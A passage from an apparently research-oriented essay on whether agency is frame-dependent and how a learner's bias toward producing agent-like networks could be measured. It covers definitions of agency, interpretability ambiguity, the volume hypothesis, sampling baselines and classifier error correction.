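*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* defends the first premise. It starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. It then claims that each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer must make.

The first claim is about the agent's boundary. If a person is using a stick, we can draw the boundary around the person alone or around both. For a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The paper cites a result by Jiang that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is.

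The second claim is about the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall does something, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. The paper uses the causal definition to decide such cases, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the variables in the model.

In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. In a model with all three variables, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading a utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

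The third claim is that having a goal depends on the frame. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. The fourth claim is that adaptation depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts. A policy that gives a fixed action for each state adapts if any change of output counts, but not if we regard the policy as one fixed function.

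*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* presents this as a philosophical argument and leaves a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. The four claims differ in strength. The claims about boundaries and goals cover nearly all systems, and the claim about adaptation covers many. The claim about the source of action is only that, in some cases, two plausible choices of variables give different answers.

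A judgement about agency can require a frame and still come out the same on every reasonable frame. An agent has to meet all the conditions, so a brick that fails to adapt on every reasonable frame is not an agent on any of them. Even when frames give different results, the difference may not affect membership in the agentic set. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement-learning system in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different utilities, and a coarser model contains one. They regard both models as accurate. The two models differ on the number of agents, but on both of them the system contains at least one.

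The second premise has less support. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls the choice of frame arbitrary, but it also leaves open which principles for choosing frames are defensible. Kenton and colleagues offer some principles for variables. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. These rules would exclude many careless models, but all three models of the thermometer seem to satisfy them.

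### How the observer's prior enters the frame

Under the intentional-stance definition, the frame also includes how much weight the observer gives to each description of a system. Orseau and colleagues call their probability of agency subjective partly for this reason. In their most general version, the weights come from the lengths of programs on a universal Turing machine, and the choice of machine limits how agent-like anything can appear.

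Suppose devices and goals of length ℓ both have weight 2^−ℓ. As before, an interpreter combined with a goal makes a device that acts exactly as an agent with that goal would. If the interpreter is c bits long, the device mixture M_d therefore contains a copy of everything in the agent mixture M_g, at 2^−c times the weight:

M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−c M_g(y | x), and so P(agent | x, y) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−c).

The limit depends on c, and c depends on the machine. On a machine with a built-in planning instruction that takes one bit, c is 1, so no system can be an agent with probability above 2/3. If the observer requires a probability of 0.95, the agentic set is empty and the ratio that defines a bias is zero divided by zero. On a machine where the interpreter takes 20 bits, the same threshold rules out no system in advance. Both machines can run every program, and the mathematics of universal priors gives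 no reason to prefer either.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a speed prior, which penalises devices for running time as well as length. Suppose each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. If the interpreter takes 2^40 operations to plan, the penalty for a device that copies an agent is now c + 40 extra bits instead of c, so the limit on the probability of agency is much weaker.

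But the formalism now counts computation for devices and not for agents, so almost everything may look like an agent. Take a device with a 200-bit program that runs for 2^30 operations, or about a billion. It scores 230 bits, 200 for the program and 30 for the running time. We can also describe it as an agent whose goal is to do whatever that program does. Stating this goal might take 210 bits, and the formalism adds nothing for the computation needed to find the agent's best actions. Leaving aside the allowance for an agent's mistakes, the agent description scores 20 bits lower, which makes the odds about a million to one that the system is an agent. The same method works for any device that is slow enough.

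To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to, for example, 2^−2ℓ. The contrived goal then counts as 420 bits, and the system is classified as a device again. This penalizes a short goal such as winning at Go very little, but long goals are more difficult. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to state how a particular family likes its house tidied, and the shortest description of a device that tidies it that way is 8,000 bits long. A robot that does this counts as an agent if we multiply the length of the goal by 1.5, which gives 7,500 bits, and as a device if we multiply it by 2, which gives 10,000. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of 2 only as an example, and it is hard to see what could justify 2 over 1.5. If a learner often returned such robots, whether it was biased toward agents could depend on this factor.

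### Whether looking inside the network helps

The mechanistic definition seems to avoid these problems, because whether a network searches or plans is apparently a fact about what it computes, however anyone chooses to describe it. But applying the definition requires saying which algorithm the network runs. In the dispute with Hubinger over counting arguments, Nora Belrose rejected the idea that there are objective facts about which algorithm a neural network implements, where an algorithm is something like a Turing machine or a Boolean circuit. Belrose also denied that such algorithms can be counted separately from the networks and the functions they compute. If Belrose is right, "it plans internally" is one way of describing the weights, and another observer might describe the same weights without mentioning planning.

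Some experiments on very small networks support Belrose. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then listed the explanations that meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms networks run. They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They could read each circuit as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms for XOR, they found 159 places in the network where one or the other might be running, with at least one for each algorithm.

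None of Méloux and colleagues' networks had exactly one circuit explanation. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, perhaps because fewer neurons were then available for each gate.

This doesn't yet refute the mechanistic definition. Two people can disagree about which neurons compute which gate and still agree about whether the network searches. The definition fails only if some network has two equally good explanations, one that includes a search and one that doesn't. A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests there may be a great many such networks.

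The theorem concerns interchange interventions, which use patching to test whether a network runs a given algorithm. Suppose we think a robot's network stores the position of the nearest dust at a certain layer. We run the network on one camera image and patch in that layer's activations from a second. If the robot then heads for the dust in the second image, as the algorithm predicts, the test supports our hypothesis. The test requires an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's activations into variables, some of which correspond to those of the algorithm.

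Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test perfectly on every network that solves the task. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be produced from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

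This would defeat an unrestricted mechanistic definition. A planner and a stored table can produce the same moves, so under these assumptions a network that only looks up its moves would also count as running the planner. There would always be a matching planner, because any policy that picks one action in each situation is optimal for some goal. Every deterministic solution that satisfied the assumptions would then be an agent, and if all the fitting solutions were of this kind, the ratio would be one for every learner.

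Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, they could align this algorithm almost perfectly with a language model of 410 million parameters at every stage, even before training, when the weights were random. The model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With linear maps, which in these experiments can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the alignment was almost perfect only once the model was fully trained.

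Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and of the activations being replaced. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. These limits apply to the proof but don't account for the experimental results, because the experiments tested the learned maps on examples held out from training. In another experiment, though, one of three algorithms for comparing pairs of inputs stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small.

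One could also allow only simple maps. The linear maps distinguished the trained language model from the untrained one, so a test restricted to them can be informative. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which such a test would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Méloux and colleagues discuss similar options. In their experiments, preferring the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Alternatively, we could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets us predict and control the network. Their networks were tiny, and they acknowledge that the problem might not arise in larger ones, but they think someone would have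 to show why.

The observer also chooses the type of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions early work that grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks and described each network as a finite-state automaton, a list of states and transitions between them. Someone could describe the Sokoban network this way without mentioning a plan.

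So the mechanistic definition also needs a frame, which must specify the permitted maps and the type of description. But evidence still limits which descriptions are acceptable. For example, when researchers edited the Sokoban network's plan, its moves often changed to match. A description that omits the plan can be equally correct, but it would have to predict the same effects and would probably be much longer.

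### Putting the frame into the claim

The simplest answer to the argument is to name the frame. The claim is then that a learner is biased toward agents relative to frame F, where F lists the boundary, the variables, the allowed goals, the rival explanations and anything else that affects the verdict. For the vacuum cleaner, F might define the system as the controller without the motors, allow only goals about dust and energy, and require a goal to predict the controller's moves better than any reactive rule of up to 500 bits.

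This shows what is wrong with the third premise. A fact should not vary with who describes it, and the ratio doesn't. It varies with the frame, and anyone who computes it relative to F gets the same number, whatever frame they would have chosen themselves. Similarly, a train can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at rest relative to its passengers, which doesn't mean that trains have no speed. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about the thermometer. Their models don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism is the way thermometers depend on blueprints in the model with the blueprint, and the overall distribution of thermometers in the model without it.

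Specifying the frame usually stops the claim from being ill-posed in the first sense, because it supplies what was missing. But if the frame makes the agentic set empty, the ratio is still undefined. Specifying the frame also makes the second sense harmless, because verdicts relative to different frames can all be true.

Naming the frame does nothing about the third. Ratios of 1.2 on one frame and 0.8 on a nearly identical one are both well defined, but neither tells us much. Naming a frame also gives no reason to care about it. Learning that a robot is an agent on one frame and a device on another doesn't help someone who wants to know whether it will cause trouble.

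### Choosing the frame that predicts best

One could instead reject the second premise and say that the best frame is the one that predicts most successfully. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames in this way. Observers could still use any frame, but how well each one predicts would be an objective matter, as Dennett says about the stance itself. If one frame clearly predicted better than the rest, only the truth value relative to that frame would matter.

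Probably no single frame is best in every case. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how four fields would describe a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist would model it as a network of tubes, each pulled toward a target density and exchanging material with its neighbours, and would see a minimal agent. A developmental biologist would see clear goal-directed behaviour, spread across parts that each pursue local goals. A computer scientist would see an optimisation process without real agency, and a cognitive scientist would probably deny agency altogether because the organism lacks memory and doesn't represent goals.

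According to Hallgren, none of these frames is simply wrong, because each predicts well in different circumstances. The control theorist's model works for stable environments and familiar disturbances, while the biologist's does better with new challenges. To choose between them by predictive success, we first have to say which situations we want to predict. For a trained AI system, we have some reason to favour situations unlike those in training, since attributing a goal is supposed to help there.

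Claims about bias face another difficulty of their own, because the ratio compares the learner's solutions with the baseline's, and different frames may suit the two. Suppose a frame that allows energy-saving goals predicts the learner's robots with an average of 1.0 bits per move and the baseline's with 1.6, while a frame without those goals needs 1.4 and 1.3 bits. An observer who looks only at the learner's robots will choose the first frame, and one who looks only at the baseline's will choose the second. In the two-place example, where a penalty for moving turned a ratio of 1 into 1.2, this choice would decide whether the learner is biased. It seems fairer to judge the frames on an equal mix of both kinds of robot, which gives averages of 1.30 and 1.35 bits and narrowly favours allowing energy-saving goals. But a difference this small might easily reverse with another sample of situations,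 so the third meaning of "ill-posed" remains a problem.

*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) gives a different reason to favour one frame over others. It distinguishes the variables an observer uses to summarise a system from those the system itself generates and uses to regulate its behaviour. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by suppressing genes for respiration before oxygen runs low. Temperature is a variable in the bacterium's own regulation, so an observer who leaves it out misses part of how the bacterium regulates itself.

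If learned networks also have variables of their own, those variables could settle part of the frame. Horibe and Suzuki think that some do. One of their examples is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. But they put artificial systems in a different category from organisms, because people assign artificial systems their objectives. If agency required objectives that people hadn't assigned, no trained network would be an agent, and the ratio would be undefined for every learner. We could drop that requirement, take only the variables from the system, and settle the goals separately. Even then, someone has to find the variables, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that what we find in a network depends heavily on which maps we allow.

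### Asserting only what holds on every frame in a family

If no single frame stands out, one can specify a family of reasonable frames and claim a bias only if the ratio is above one on all of them. To see when this is possible, define for each fitting solution s the number

r(s) = L(s | C(S)) / B(s | C(S)),

which is how many times more probable s is under the learner than under the baseline. The ratio for any agentic set is the average of r(s) over the solutions in the set, weighted by their baseline probabilities. Adding solutions to the set raises the ratio if their average r is higher than the current ratio and lowers it if their average is lower. So a disagreement about which solutions are agents matters only to the extent that the disputed solutions have a different r from the rest.

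Suppose the vacuum cleaner's fitting controllers are of four kinds.

| Kind of controller | Baseline | Learner | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that corrects for miswired wheels | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Reactive dust-seeker | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Wall-follower | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Fixed route | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

Under a strict frame, only the planners count as agents, and the ratio is 3. Under a frame that also includes the dust-seekers, it is 60 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or 2. If we allow goals about walls as well, the wall-followers also count, and the ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. It would also be 1.5 under an odd frame that included the wall-followers but not the dust-seekers. These frames classify half of the baseline's controllers differently, yet all of them imply a bias toward agents, because the planners, which count as agents under every frame, have an r well above one,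 and none of the disputed controllers has an r below one.

A claim of this kind has one truth value for the whole family, so it is not ill-posed in the second sense. It is not ill-posed in the third sense either, as long as the family includes the small changes people worry about. For example, if the family includes every factor from 1 to 3 by which the observer might multiply the length of a goal, nobody needs to defend choosing 2 over 1.5.

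But we may then have nothing to assert. If we include a frame that allows every goal, all the controllers are agents, the ratio is exactly one, and the claim of a bias fails however strong the effect is on the other frames. The family therefore has to leave out frames that exclude nothing, which seems reasonable, since they don't distinguish agents from anything. But the frames in the two-place example that did exclude something gave ratios of 1, 1.2 and 0.8. If we keep all three, we can claim neither a bias toward agents nor a bias away from them, and the claim is again ill-posed in the first sense unless we count it as false whenever the frames disagree.

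Someone also has to choose the family of frames, so a critic could make the original argument again about that choice. I think this objection is less damaging than it looks, because people only need to agree on which frames are reasonable enough to include, and they can often do that even when they disagree about which frame is right.

### Treating agency as a matter of degree

Some of the instability comes from reducing a quantity that varies continuously to a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the observer gives each controller a score for agency between 0 and 1. Under the learner, 10 per cent of the controllers score 0.9 and 60 per cent score 0.51. Under the baseline, 20 per cent score 0.9 and 20 per cent score 0.51. In both cases, the rest score 0.

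With a threshold of 0.5, agents make up 70 per cent of the learner's controllers and 40 per cent of the baseline's, a ratio of 1.75. If a slight change in the frame lowers the middle score from 0.51 to 0.49, those shares fall to 10 per cent and 20 per cent, so the ratio falls to 0.5 and the verdict reverses. The ratio of average scores changes much less, from 1.40 (0.396 divided by 0.282) to 1.38.

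Treating agency as a matter of degree therefore helps with the third meaning of "ill-posed", at least for small changes in the scores. It doesn't help much with the second, because the observer still needs a frame to calculate the scores. In the two-place example, Xu and Rivera's graded measure gave the same conflicting results as the yes-or-no definition.

It also introduces a new choice, which is how to scale the scores. An average is meaningful only if the distances between scores are, and nobody has shown that a controller with a score of 0.8 is twice as much of an agent as one with 0.4. If another observer cubes all the scores, every controller stays in the same order, but the averages become 0.152 for the learner and 0.172 for the baseline. The ratio falls to 0.88, so the learner now appears to be biased away from agents.

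To avoid this, we can compare the two distributions at every threshold. If the learner returned controllers above each possible score at least as often as the baseline did, its average score would be at least as high as the baseline's under any rescaling that kept the scores in the same order. The learner in this example fails that test. It is biased toward weak agents and away from strong ones, because it returns more controllers with a score of at least 0.5 than the baseline does, but only half as many with a score of 0.9.

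## How could a claimed bias toward agents be measured?

Measuring a bias toward agents requires two samples of networks that solve the same task, one from the learner and one from the baseline, and a way to tell which networks are agents. The hard parts are drawing the baseline sample and classifying the networks accurately.

### An experiment from start to finish

Suppose the experimenter simulates the robot vacuum cleaner in small flats of 5 by 5 squares. Both agents and non-agents must be able to succeed in training, so wall-following and route planning must each be able to collect all the dust in the time allowed. To check this, the experimenter can write a wall-follower and a planner by hand and train networks to copy their moves. If a copy of each cleans every training flat, the network can at least produce both kinds of behaviour. The network also needs a memory, because without one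 it couldn't adapt to miswired wheels while its weights were frozen, and nothing would count as an agent under the causal definition.

The choice of flats affects the result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the systems often ran to the end and missed it. This happened less when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. The share of agents may similarly depend on how varied the flats are, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement with more and less variety.

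Next, the experimenter trains 1,000 networks, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the flats, and stops each run when the network cleans every training flat. For the baseline, the experimenter draws weights at random from the same distribution as the starting weights and keeps the first 200 networks that clean every training flat. The people who classify the networks shouldn't know which sample each one came from.

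For the intentional-stance definition, they run each network in several hundred new flats and compare how well the best allowed goal and the best reactive rule predict its moves. For the causal definition, they swap the wires to the wheels without changing the weights and check whether the robot is cleaning properly again within 200 steps. For the mechanistic definition, they probe the network for alternative routes, then edit those routes to see whether the robot's path changes. The results might look like this.

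| Definition | Agents among trained networks | Agents in the baseline | Ratio | 95% interval | Range of ratios across frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional-stance | 600 of 1,000 | 80 of 200 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.1 |
| Causal | 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 200 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Mechanistic | 300 of 1,000 | 30 of 200 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 1.6 to 2.3 |

The interval shows the uncertainty that comes from sampling a limited number of networks. If the shares of agents are p_L and p_B in samples of n_L and n_B networks, it runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

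k = exp( 1.96 √( (1 − p_L)/(n_L p_L) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B) ) ).

For the mechanistic definition, k is about 1.4. Training 10,000 networks instead of 1,000 would hardly change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 agents in the baseline.

The last column comes from classifying the same networks again with other thresholds, allowed goals and permitted maps. In this example, the learner is biased toward agents in the mechanistic sense and away from agents in the causal sense. Under the intentional-stance definition, the interval lies above one, but some frames give a ratio below one. Training more networks would narrow the interval but not the range across frames.

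If agents are rare, the experimenter may find none in the baseline. With none among 200 networks, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of the trained networks were agents, the experimenter could then conclude only that the ratio of the two shares was probably at least 20.

### How researchers have estimated a learner's distribution

The idea of comparing many trained networks with randomly drawn ones comes mainly from Mingard and colleagues, although Valle Pérez and colleagues had made a similar comparison on a simpler task. In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images to train a million copies of a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits. They defined a function as a list of labels for 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, functions. They compared the trained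 networks with a million draws from a Gaussian process, which approximates the functions computed by randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and the random draws mislabelled 1.61 per cent. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random draws.

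This is very close agreement, but a strong bias toward a rare kind of solution is still possible. The remaining functions made up 2.30 per cent of the trained networks and 0.04 per cent of the random draws. If the agentic set were exactly those functions, the ratio would be nearly 60.

Measuring a bias toward agents should take far fewer runs than measuring the frequency of each function, because the experimenter needs only the total share of the agentic set. A thousand networks can give a useful estimate even if no two of them have the same policy.

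Later researchers have disagreed about whether trained networks resemble random ones that fit the data. Much of the dispute concerns the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise well mainly because weight settings that generalise well take up much more space than the others that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network labelled its whole training set correctly, a method called guess and check. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, but the experiments used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and a simulation method from molecular physics, and found that in many cases typical weights that fit the data generalised about as well as SGD's or better.

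Pakman and colleagues tested intermediate-sized training sets of digit and clothing images. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The table shows the accuracy of one of their networks on new images of digits. The second column shows the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training set.

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
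|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The average gap across three networks and both kinds of image fell from 26.8 points to 13.6 and then to 10.7. But for a deeper network trained on digits, the gap rose from 8.3 points to 12.6 between 300 and 600 images.

So the amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement, but a gap of 13.5 points is still large. Pakman and colleagues found that the number of weight settings that fit the training data falls rapidly on either side of the most common accuracy. Random sampling would therefore almost never produce a network as accurate as a typical trained one. For networks with at least 85 per cent accuracy, the ratio would presumably be enormous, even with 600 training images. If agency were correlated with generalising well, the ratio for agents could be large too.

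A ratio measured on one small network may not hold for a larger one, even with the same task and optimiser, because the network's width and depth also matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves this for guess and check in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. Guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

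### How far random sampling scales

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as a task requires more correct choices. If a fraction p of random weight settings fit the training data, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. Suppose cleaning the training flats requires 20 correct choices between left and right, and a random network has an even chance of getting each one right. About one draw in a million then succeeds, so a baseline of 200 networks takes about 210 million draws. If the task requires 50 choices, a single baseline network takes about 10^15 draws.

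Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm so that they didn't have to rely on random sampling to find rare weight settings. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings, changing a few weights at a time, and keeps an estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a proposed change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old is the estimate for the current combination and g_new is the estimate for the proposed one. After every step, it raises the estimate for the combination it is now at. This pushes the walk away from common combinations until it visits every combination about equally often. By then, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true number of settings with each combination.

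The experimenter could adapt this method by replacing test accuracy with a score for agency. The estimates for networks with perfect training scores would give the baseline's share of agents directly. But the algorithm must calculate the agency score at every step. The networks of Pakman and colleagues had only about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, yet the runs with 300 or 600 images took between 412 million and 969 million steps per walk, and the longest lasted 645 hours. If scoring a network for agency took one second, 412 million steps would take 13 years. A quicker score would probably be less accurate.

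Random sampling is impractical for language models, even very small ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* considers Pythia 31M, which has only 31 million parameters. It estimates a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that randomly drawn weights would be close to the trained ones and give nearly the same behaviour.

One can estimate such a probability without making the draws, by measuring the volume of the region around the trained weights. The simplest estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and a better method still tends to underestimate. Errors anywhere near that size would hide a twofold difference. Even an exact volume for the region around one agent wouldn't give the share of agents, because there may be many such regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly argues that the volume hypothesis can be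 true even if each region of good solutions is small, as long as there are enough of them.

For large networks, the only practical baseline may be another training procedure. The experimenter can then learn whether one procedure produces more agents than the other, but not whether either produces more than choosing weights at random would.

### How classification errors distort the result

Suppose 1 per cent of networks are agents, and a test flags 90 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of non-agents. Out of 10,000 networks, 100 are agents and 9,900 are not. The test flags 90 agents and 495 non-agents, so the measured share of agents is 5.85 per cent, and only about 15 per cent of the flagged networks are agents.

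To correct for this, write p for the true share, s for the proportion of agents that the test catches, f for the proportion of non-agents that it flags, and q for the reported share. Then

q = sp + f(1 − p).

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(s − f), and so

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 0.01, as it should be.

Without this correction, the ratio is misleading too. If 2 per cent of the learner's solutions and 1 per cent of the baseline's are agents, the true ratio is 2. The test classifies 6.7 per cent and 5.85 per cent as agents, a ratio of only 1.15. When the error rates are the same for both samples, they move the ratio toward one.

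If the test's error rates differ between the two samples, the results can show a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose that 1 per cent of each sample are agents and the test detects 90 per cent of them, but it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the baseline's non-agents and only 5 per cent of the learner's, perhaps because researchers developed it on trained networks. The measured rate of agents is then 10.8 per cent for the baseline and 5.85 per cent for the learner, a ratio of 0.54 when the true ratio is 1. The experimenter therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each sample.

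When agents are rare, the correction is very sensitive to f. A reported share of 5.85 per cent would mean that 2.2 per cent of the networks were agents if f were 4 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent if f were 5.5 per cent. To measure an f of about 5 per cent to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, the experimenter would need to test about 7,300 networks known to be non-agents.

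A doctor can check a quick test for a disease against a biopsy, but there is no agreed equivalent for agency, as Xu and Rivera acknowledge when discussing their classifier. Even with a single definition, researchers may disagree about whether a system meets it. Taufeeque and colleagues and a later study, for example, reached different conclusions about whether the same Sokoban network searches.

The problem is easier for the intentional-stance definition, because whether a network counts as an agent depends only on a score that the experimenter can calculate more carefully. For example, the experimenter could run a few hundred networks in every possible small flat, search thoroughly for the goal that best explains each network, and use the results to find the error rates of a quicker test. Those error rates are relative to the chosen frame, which is enough to calculate the ratio.

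For the mechanistic definition, the experimenter could check the test on networks built by hand, some that plan and others that look up their moves. But these networks are probably tidier than ones that emerged from training or a random draw, so the test might do better on them than on the networks of interest.

One can also estimate error rates without any known examples by using two tests. Applying both tests to both samples gives six independent proportions, which are generally enough to solve for the two shares of agents and the four error rates. This works only if the shares differ, each test has the same error rates in both samples, and the tests err independently. The last condition seems doubtful, since a network with an unusually effective set of habits could pass both tests without being an agent.

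### What evaluations of language models measure

Researchers have tested language models for goal-directedness, but these tests measure properties of particular trained models. Everitt and colleagues gave their eight models three tasks besides building a tall tower. The models had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build such towers despite random errors and distractions, and do the same after first measuring the blocks.

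The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers measured how readily each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is to some extent a stable property of a model.

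A stable property is useful for classifying models, but it doesn't show whether a learner is biased. Everitt and colleagues ran each model with 30 random seeds on each task. The seeds varied the test, not the training, so all of a model's runs tested the same trained solution. Suppose a model scores 0.8, and retraining it from other starting points would give scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Ten thousand more tests would measure the 0.8 more precisely but would not measure the other scores. Testing eight models doesn't solve this, because they came from different training procedures and there is no baseline. Companies also choose which models to release, so a released model may not be typical of what its training procedure produces.

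A model may also score low only because training gave it a goal other than the one in the prompt, such as keeping its answers short.

Looking inside a model can make its failures easier to interpret. Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's map, so probing helps to distinguish a mistaken belief from a failure to pursue the goal. Probing could make a classifier more accurate, but this experiment covered only one trained model.

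A more feasible way to study a learner would be to fine-tune several hundred copies of one language model, changing only the random seed and the order of the examples. The learner would be the fine-tuning procedure together with the starting model, and the baseline could be another procedure that reaches the same score. This would not measure any bias from the original training, because every copy would inherit it.

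### Whether anyone has measured the share of agents

No published study seems to have measured what share of a learner's solutions are agents across many training runs, let alone compared that share with a baseline. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) probably has the closest design. It trained over 1,000 networks to reach an object in a maze, changing only the random seed between runs of the same experiment. Simplifying the maze cut each run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so 1,000 runs take about 670 hours instead of 40,000.

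Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained the first 100 networks to reach a yellow line, then offered each a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most chose the gem. When it was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The researchers attribute much of this apparent split between following colour and following shape to which colour channel each network had learned to use, since yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green.

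In the same study, several of the 512 networks trained to reach a white line behaved unlike all the rest. One navigated very well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a kind of solution appears once in 500 runs, a sample of 100 runs has an 82 per cent chance of missing it.

These experiments estimate how a learner distributes its solutions over different preferences. They don't sort agents from non-agents, and they have no baseline of randomly drawn networks. In the Sokoban work, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for planning in separately trained networks, but they examined only five and also had no baseline. AISI asks whether training has phases in which networks have different mesa-objectives, or none, and says it knows of no prior work on this question.
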